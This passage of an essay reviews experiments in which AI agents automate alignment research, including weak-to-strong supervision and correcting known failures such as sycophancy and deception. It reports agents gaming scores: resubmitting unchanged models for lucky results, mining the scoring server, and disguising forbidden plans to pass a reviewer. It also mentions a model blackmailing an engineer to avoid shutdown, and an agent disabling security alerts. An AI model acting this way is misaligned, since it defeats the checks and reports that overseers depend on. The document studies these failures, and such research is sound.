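One reader of the paper objected that it overstates the risk of false confidence. The reader argued that people know AI-generated research is unreliable and will trust it less, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. This seems likely for careful researchers, though a company in a hurry may be less strict. Such distrust would reduce the danger of false confidence, but it would also limit how much AI speeds up alignment research. The field could produce a thousand times as much research and learn only slightly faster.

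### Leike's reply

Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but denies that this has to delay it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he points to several parts of the field where researchers already have usable scores. One is the supervision of strong models by weaker ones, which they measure by performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

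Anthropic also uses automated audits to score its finished models. One AI tries to get the model to misbehave, for instance by telling it that it will soon be shut down unless it harms someone, and another AI judges how the model responds. Leike says this method is very imperfect but has been useful. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and fairly simple changes to its training had removed almost all of one kind of misbehaviour. For areas without a score, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and improving it until agents find it hard to cheat.

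Leike adds that decisions requiring research taste (skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) take a very small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, the work would go 20 times faster by Amdahl's law, which is more than is needed to count as large help. If an agent has poor taste, researchers could let it try many things, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times.

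He also returns to his 2022 argument that the AI need only be about as good at alignment research as human researchers are. He adds that they could still understand such an AI's work, since it would be in their own field. If people could have worked out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI could too.

The first of these points has held up best. Anthropic has since set automated alignment researchers (agents that propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results) to work on problems with a score. It concluded from its experiment on weak supervision that such research is already practical. But a score is useful only if it measures what people care about, and a reader of Leike's post doubted that PGR (performance gap recovered) captures the hard part of supervising superhuman AI. Leike wrote that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them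 for much of 2025. In an April 2026 post on X, he said that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that judging it takes research taste.

The share of a researcher's time that goes to taste is a poor measure of how much taste matters. That share may be small because running experiments takes up so much of the day. If agents return twenty times as many results, people will have twenty times as many to judge, unless they leave most of them unread. An hour spent choosing the wrong question can also waste months of an agent's work.

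Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sees the bottleneck as turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining deception well enough to write a test for it. In three of the five research programmes that Africa's team was pursuing, the researchers said explicitly that they had not yet found the right questions. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026, but to make the work of finding questions about twice as productive, with no dramatic change for 18 months.

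### Whether judgement can be kept separate

In a direct reply to Leike's post, Pfau argues that research requires fuzzy judgement throughout, so people cannot check that judgement separately. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. Leike's remedies assume that people know which decisions need checking. If Pfau is right, checking every judgement call would take too long, and agents that share a bias would get many of them wrong in the same direction. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, which thousands of copies of one model would not do.

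Leike agreed that shared errors were a real worry. He expected people to keep checking the important results for some time, and to change the agents' instructions when they found a repeated mistake. He also thought that most small judgement calls don't matter much. That is probably true of any one of them, but less clearly true of many biased in the same direction. If agents tend to leave out plots that make a method look bad, the literature as a whole will be too favourable even if each omission is trivial.

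Pfau also worried that an agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week might develop a sense of what is worth trying that it can't explain. People would then have to either let it direct the research without understanding its choices, or hold it back and lose much of the speed. Leike's assurance that people can read the work of a human-level researcher does not fully answer this worry, because people can read a paper without knowing whether its question was the right one.

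Despite these doubts, Irving and Pfau are trying to automate alignment research. In June 2026 they and others announced Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders describe automated alignment as "possible, if not necessarily in time". They plan to rely heavily on theory, because a computer or another mathematician can check a proof, and to test the theory by experiment to catch errors that either method would miss alone. AI has already disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But somebody still has to choose the definitions, and a proof that uses the wrong definition of honesty would not make a model honest, even if the proof were correct.

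### What each side would have to show

Optimists would have to show that when agents raise a score, they also improve what the score is supposed to measure. An agent's method should still work on unfamiliar faults that people planted without telling the agent. People would also have to show that they can find mistakes in a large body of agents' research. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, looks for them. They also propose giving agents the notes and code from human projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, to see whether the agents could continue the work as well as people did.

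*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) is a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that measures whether models prefer the same ones as experienced researchers. A high score would suggest that a model could take over some of those researchers' choices, but it could not show that the choices were right. If the researchers share a bias, a model would score better by sharing it too.

Sceptics have a plausible mechanism but few measurements to support it. They would have to show that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research of similar difficulty, and that a different company's model also misses those errors when it checks the work. To show that errors are correlated, they could give many agents the same open question and count how often the agents make the same mistake.

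They would also need to show that poor judgement holds back alignment more than capabilities. Capabilities researchers need taste too, and an agent that chooses bad experiments wastes a company's chips. But a bad idea in capabilities research eventually leads to a disappointing model, while a bad idea in alignment may lead to one that only looks safe. Irving expects AI's fuzzy skills to lag behind its skill at checkable tasks, but not by years. Even a lag of a few months could be harmful if AI research speeds up as sharply as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

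The sceptics' argument gives little reason to doubt that AI can help noticeably, since it can run experiments and write code while people still choose the questions. The argument is much stronger against letting AI take over the research. People would then have to trust its judgement on questions they cannot check, and all the tests above use problems to which somebody already knows the answer.

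## An experiment in which AI agents worked on supervising stronger models

In April 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme reported an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research largely on their own (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem with a numerical score. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and built on one another's results, and reached a far higher score than two of the authors had reached by hand. Leike, one of the five authors, had argued in 2022 that computing power could make up for a shortage of talented researchers if people could pick out the good ideas. In this experiment, a computer could pick them out by their scores.

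### Learning from a weaker teacher

Companies align today's models partly by having people rate their answers. This may stop working once a model can write a million lines of complicated code that no rater can follow. Researchers can't yet experiment on models that far beyond them, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a substitute when they were on OpenAI's Superalignment team. A small model stands in for the people, and a larger one stands in for the superhuman AI. The procedure has three steps:

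1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the weak teacher label new examples, mistakes included. Train the large model on those labels and measure its accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

These three figures give the performance gap recovered (PGR), the score that Leike cited:

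PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the large model reaches 75% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75. A method that leaves it at 55%, worse than its teacher, has a PGR of −0.25.

The large model can beat its teacher because it may already have learned the right answers from its training text, in which case the teacher only has to show it what the task is. When Burns and colleagues had a model at the level of GPT-2 teach GPT-4, plain training typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. They raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding GPT-4 for giving confident answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. But plain training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This is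 more worrying because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues chose the same kind of task, judging which of two chatbot replies is better. Their teacher was a Qwen model with about half a billion weights, and the stronger model was a newer Qwen model with about 4 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. The test included both replies like those in the training data and replies from datasets that neither model had trained on.

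Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that did not contain the correct answers. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and stored their code where the others could use it. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. In one, the strong model learns only from the labels the teacher was confident about. In another, it learns to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

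The agents started with the authors' code for these methods. Within five days, the nine of them reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work. Running Claude and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. If the teacher and the ceiling were at 60% and 80%, as in the example above, the authors' best method would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' best method 79.4%.

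### How one of the methods works

Many of the agents' methods are ways of deciding which of the teacher's labels to trust. One that reached a PGR of 0.78, named EM Posterior, weighs each label against the strong model's own first guess:

1. Before any training, the strong model compares replies A and B several times, with the question worded differently and the replies in either order. Its average leaning is its first guess.
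2. For each pair of replies, the method records how confident the teacher was, how steady the strong model's leaning was and whether the two agreed. It uses these to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on pairs like this one.
3. It combines the first guess with the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule, to get a probability that A is better.
4. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, then uses the trained model's predictions to improve the estimates. It goes through this cycle twice.

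Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46

or about 61%, so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance that A is better falls to about 21%, and the teacher's label stands. The method never needs to see a correct answer.

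Another method adjusts the strong model until its judgments are confident and stay the same when two replies are swapped, since their order shouldn't affect which one is better. It reached a PGR of 0.93. A stranger method reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model internally represents similar texts.

The agents' methods became more complicated at first, but the PGR kept rising after the complexity levelled off, so their success did not come only from adding more tricks. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that judging research is easier than doing it, although they already knew from the score which methods were worth reading about.

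### Why different starting directions helped

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. In one team, a person gave each agent a different short, deliberately vague direction. The other team had no such directions. Clark (2026) quotes an example of a direction given to the first team in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The example was to combine weak supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without giving it any labels).

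The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that they still reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.69. But the directed team improved faster and finished higher.

This is probably because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas first. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread among them. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents are working in one family and about 3.2 bits if each is working in a different one. The entropy dropped quickly in the undirected team but dropped much less in the directed one.

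This is a mild case of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which many copies of a model provide much less independent thinking than one would expect from their number. Here, a line or two of human advice reduced the problem, because people already knew a range of approaches worth trying. They might not be able to list approaches for a problem that nobody understands well.

The comparison is also weak evidence that giving agents directions helps in general. The experiment had only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also found no benefit from varied human directions on other alignment problems.

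More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In development runs, which were less careful than the main comparison, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no set procedure. Without one, an agent would often run a quick, small-scale test of an idea before starting full training. Agents also did much worse when they had to work from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and an agent without a list could have dropped them sooner.

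### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method that agents find by trying to raise one score may depend on quirks of the data used to calculate that score. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods found on the chat task on two other tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether computer code was correct. They allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself.

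The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on answers the strong model gave before training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

The researchers then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

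The method failed partly because it can correct a teacher only when the strong model gives one reply a clearly higher probability of being better, and Sonnet 4's base model usually didn't. In the earlier example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and picks B. If the strong model had initially given A a 52% chance of being better, instead of 70%, the teacher's choice would lower that chance to about 42%. The method would then keep the teacher's label, as ordinary training would. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had asked the question badly by making the model answer A or B at once. Letting it reason first might have produced a clearer preference.

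Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested was EM Posterior, which scored well below the best method's 0.97. It is therefore unclear how the best method would perform on a production model. The trial does show that a method can more than triple the human score on a small model without measurably improving a large one.

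### Cheating and lucky scores

The agents also engaged in reward hacking. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the correct answers, so they no longer needed the teacher. Others used the scoring server to learn about the answers, or made many nearly identical attempts and kept whichever scored best by luck. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

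The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because mathematics and code were the easiest tasks to cheat on. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

Honest entries can have inflated scores too. If agents submit many predictions and keep whichever score best, some of the improvement is luck. Experiments by Burns and colleagues give an idea of how large this effect can be. Choosing when to stop training by looking at the correct answers raised PGR by about 0.05 on the chatbot task and 0.15 on language tasks. Those gains came from using the answers for one decision, while the agents could use their scores for any number of decisions.

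The true figure is therefore probably below 0.97. But luck with the chat data would not have carried over to mathematics, so the 0.94 there is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. Human researchers face the same temptation. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the correct answers many times, but set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

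### How fair the human comparison was

The two authors tuned four existing methods, while the nine agents could invent new ones and had the authors' work to start from. The agents also had 800 hours, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would put in by working eight hours a day for seven days.

The online post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That is quite possible, but nobody has tested it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, likewise describe the human comparison as "bounded". A fairer test would give a team of experienced researchers the same freedom to invent methods, computing power and number of scored attempts as the agents had.

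The objection bears heavily on whether Claude is a better researcher than people are, but less on whether it is useful. Much of an agent's value is that it can run hundreds of experiments without getting tired, and few laboratories could spare people to do the same. The agents' price advantage was also smaller than it looks at $22 an hour. Their work cost about $18,000, and at $160 an hour the authors' 112 hours would have cost about the same, not counting computing. The agents still achieved much more for the money.

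### What the result implies about speed

PGR measures how good a method is, not how long people would need to find one equally good, so dividing 0.97 by 0.23 doesn't show that AI makes alignment research four times as fast. People might have found such a method in a month or given up. A method at 0.97 also has almost nothing left to gain on that task, so PGR can't measure much further improvement there.

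The five days also don't include most of the work on the project. People chose the problem, built three datasets, removed clues that gave away the answers, set up the scoring server, looked for cheating and interpreted the results. Clark writes that people's only meaningful role was suggesting research directions, which overlooks nearly all of this work.

Suppose a similar project takes ten weeks, five of which people would spend searching for a good method, and agents can do that search in one week. The project then takes six weeks, which is about 1.7 times as fast. That speedup would count as noticeable help if it applied to the whole field, but it applies only to projects with a search that a computer can score.

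Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This seems too optimistic even for problems like theirs. A thousand agents can try a thousand ideas at once, but if each training run takes up to two hours, they may have time for only a few rounds in a working day. The agents in the experiment did well partly by learning from earlier results, and adding more agents would not produce those results sooner.

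### From finding ideas to designing tests

The authors conclude more broadly that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. People would spend their time finding metrics that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws in the metrics. Anthropic, like Leike, thinks the volume of the agents' work may make up for their lack of research taste.

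The researchers' experience gives this limited support. The agents came up with plenty of ideas, while the researchers struggled to build tests that the agents could not cheat on. But having many ideas can make up for a lack of research taste only where a score can rank the results. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent cannot decide which hypotheses to consider, or what evidence would settle a question, by trying to raise a score.

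*takes on automating alignment* is more hopeful and suggests that researchers could turn many more problems into scored ones. For example, an agent could look for harmful examples in a model's training data and be scored on how much the model's misbehaviour falls for each example removed. This would probably produce useful results, but someone would still have to check that the measure of misbehaviour covered what people were worried about.

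The AI safety group Arcadia Impact ran into this difficulty in 2026, with teams of four to six Claude agents. Its account of three such projects, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes one in which the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post while an AI judge scored their drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied at random, and they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score.

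In another project, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they could no longer use it to measure progress. They then devised harder tests and used these to find a method that worked. A second team behaved in much the same way. Arcadia considered this project by far the most successful of the three.

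That project complicates the claim about the bottleneck, because the agents did some of the evaluation design. It also shows that the need for people to understand and check the work can limit speed. The agents described their work in increasingly private jargon, and the researchers found it hard to tell what they were doing. A team can produce a couple of hundred submissions in 16 hours, and somebody has to decide which of them to believe. Wen and colleagues had not yet had this trouble, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable.

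Anthropic chose weak supervision, a problem that can be scored, partly because progress on it could help overcome the shortage of good scores elsewhere. If a weak teacher can reliably bring out everything a strong model knows, people could use the same methods to train agents on the many tasks that have no score and that people can judge only imperfectly, such as planning a research project.

For this to work, the methods would have to be general, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that they aren't yet. The small models also had an advantage that future models may lack. Their original training data included a vast amount of human writing, which probably contained many examples of people judging things well, so further training only had to bring that ability out. Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman model's best knowledge may not appear in anything people have written,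 which could make it harder to draw out. Such a model would also have detailed knowledge of people, and might learn to predict what its human teachers would say, including their mistakes. The strong Qwen model was less likely to have become good at imitating a weaker one.

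## An experiment in which AI agents corrected known alignment failures

AI companies already know many ways in which their models misbehave, and researchers have built public benchmarks for a good number of them. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave AI agents the job of training this misbehaviour out of other models. Two of the three authors had also worked on the weak-supervision experiment in April. They chose ten failures that researchers have studied widely and that a model in public use could plausibly show:

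| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that a user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or web page |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise shows it knows to be false |
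| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents reduced all ten alignment failures, and the improvements carried over to tests they had never seen. This is the best evidence so far that agents can do a useful part of alignment research with little help, but it is limited to failures that people had already found, described and learned to measure.

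### How the agents worked

The models to be corrected were small and openly available, with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a model that still had plenty of room to improve.

Each run began with four Claude agents searching earlier research and writing a shared survey of methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried, then picked a method. It had to write a short paper describing the method before training, so that it couldn't make up a rationale once it knew the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one powerful AI chip to train the small model, and a separate program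 scored the model. The agent posted the score for the others and began again, with a file of notes as its only memory.

The most important rule was that agents could not use text from Claude or any other stronger model as training data. Claude behaves much better than a model with 2 billion weights, so without this rule an agent could have trained the small model to copy Claude's answers. That method would not help align a model stronger than any that already exists.

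In the best method for correcting deception, an agent trained the small model on its own answers to plain questions, so that it would give the same answers under pressure. When asked plainly, the model correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it might say Sydney if a user offered a tip for a pleasing answer, or if it had to continue a document containing the mistake. This training alone might have taught the model to contradict anything a user added. The agent therefore also wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, and trained the model to accept the true statement and correct the false one.

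### A score that punishes neglect

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the scoring program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed, in the same way as PGR but with a perfect score as the ceiling. It then combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on the other. An ordinary average would be 45.5%, but the geometric mean is

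√(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. A method that closes 30% of both gaps scores 30% and easily beats it. If a method leaves any benchmark no better than before, it scores zero.

This made a large difference. The winning method for sycophancy closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but scored only 26% overall, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third.

Chen and colleagues had good reason to be this strict. When they scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of that gap. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three larger teams, each working against a single jailbreak benchmark, also made good progress on it but almost none elsewhere. A separate check rejected some of their methods, which had raised the score by making the model refuse nearly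 everything. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

### How far the improvements carried over

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues had kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then ran automated audits with a tool called Petri, in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

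The gains look more modest in the audits, where an AI judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Training lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1 on prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 on deception, although the agents had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't say whether the later progress really improved behaviour so little.

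The hidden benchmarks were also less different from the others than they might sound, because each had to involve the same cause of misbehaviour in new circumstances. The researchers treated lying because a user applies pressure and lying because somebody told the model to as separate problems, and they did not expect a fix for one to fix the other.

Training also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The rules disqualified methods that damaged general ability, but the tests were so small that a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count. In an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the chosen methods preserved general ability. They later changed this to "largely preserves", which fits the numbers better.

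A model can also look safer because it refuses more requests. In two further runs, teams of twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in much larger models, of 32 and 72 billion weights. Fixing one kind seldom made another significantly worse, and the average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. The agents found much larger gains in safety only by making the model less helpful. The highest-scoring attempt on the smaller model scored more than twice as high as the best allowed attempt, but it broke the rule against refusing more harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 attempts that the checks rejected.

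### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and averaged 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues turned every idea into code and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

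The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, or 32 hours of work in total. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so this came to roughly $130, not counting the chips for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

The average includes three failures on which no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

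The comparison puts the human researchers at an important disadvantage, as the authors acknowledge. The researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a result. Under a geometric mean, a plan with one badly chosen setting can score zero, and the researcher had no chance to correct it. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark caused it and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck.

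On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, averaged over several runs, with a human average of 20%. This compares the agents' best attempts with the typical human one. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead over the best human proposal, which Claude's best method beat by only 20%. The person who wrote that proposal had never run the experiment but had the same central idea as Claude, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without it.

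The result therefore shows the value of being able to try things easily more than it shows who has better ideas. The agents mostly refined known methods, and on sycophancy 98% of their attempts used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising, the winner for power seeking was much safer in audits than before, but the winner for sycophancy was barely safer than the untrained model.

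Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they did not. In another test, on jailbreaks, each of the five agents started from a different human idea. The team tried a wider range of approaches at first, but within about 20 attempts it had settled on much the same one as the other teams.

Every one of these runs began with a survey of human research, so the results don't show that the agents could do without human ideas. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap when they had such a survey and 21% when they did not, though chance could explain the difference because each version was run only once. One more suggestion from a person seems to add little when hundreds of papers already exist, but there are few papers to survey on a failure that has only just appeared.

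### Cheating

After the runs, Claude models read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%), which were excluded. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, as Arcadia's agents had done. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that was already good.

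The design probably made cheating harder than in the April experiment, because the agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor may have missed some cases. It read the agents' written reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating. Newer models may reveal less of their plans in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

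### A trial on Claude itself

In April, one of the agents' weak-supervision methods had made no measurable difference to a production model. Chen and colleagues had more success when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, so the trial resembled, on a small scale, having one generation of AI align the next.

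Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic describes the new data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

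That comparison favours the agent, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this particular audit score and kept its best attempt, while Anthropic's full training also has to deal with behaviour that the audit did not measure. No one checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would normally want to do. The trial shows that an agent can quickly correct specified faults in a very capable model, but not that 60 hours of an agent's time could replace most of a company's alignment work.

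### When a better score does not mean a better model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem while doing the same kind of work by hand. They tested Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind brought it to about 1%.

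By training on dilemmas like those in the test, they almost solved the problem as measured by that test, but they did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They then tried training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. This worked as well on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better in the audits.

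An agent trying to lower the blackmail rate would have had little reason to prefer the second set of data. Kutasov and colleagues preferred it because they thought blackmail in the test was a symptom of a broader fault, and they had a separate audit to check this. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training of this kind can leave researchers worse informed than before, because it removes the symptom without fixing most of the underlying fault.

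Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using several benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and an audit. These precautions worked well for the failure each team was trying to fix. But in the trial on Claude, the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the audit could not serve as an independent check. Researchers who let agents train against their best audit need a different audit to check whether the training worked.

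The difficulty remains. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark, not a measurement, but Lindsey's team investigates what goes wrong in Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic had by then been using the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on those models for several generations.

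### Failures that have no benchmark

Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test would almost never catch them. Others have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, but they could become dangerous in stronger ones. Chen and colleagues also left out the problems that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most, such as supervising work that people cannot judge and getting a model to reveal what it knows. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds failures whose consequences are too serious to risk seeing in real use. An existing benchmark can also stop being informative once models recognise it as a test and behave differently.

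People often discover a new failure by accident. In one case that OpenAI describes, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent also turned off security alerts. Somebody had to notice this before anyone could write a test for it. OpenAI now gives other agents a lot of computing power to search for such behaviour, and its researchers turn what the agents find into fixed tests. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. This could give automated researchers a steady supply of new test scores to improve, though only for failures that the agents can provoke and recognise.

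Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the next generation of models' failures from those of earlier generations. It would have only a few generations to learn from, and would probably be least reliable when a new model was very different from the last.

A failure that people can measure may still take a long time to observe. The teams could make about 150 attempts in two days because each needed only half an hour of training and a short test. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for two days, five agents would need 30 rounds to make 150 attempts, and the tests alone would take 60 days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

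## Tests of AI agents on open-ended research

In the experiments on weak supervision and on known alignment failures, agents had a score to improve, but much of alignment research has no such score. A few experiments have tested agents on more open-ended work. The agents did the engineering well, but they dropped ideas after weak tests and overstated the importance of small or lucky results.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

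Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. Those researchers, who had spent months on the questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The first question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. This bears on alignment because a model's personality affects, among other things, how readily it engages in reward hacking. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, even before anyone knows the correct answers.

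Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips and full internet access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and later asked for more readable drafts.

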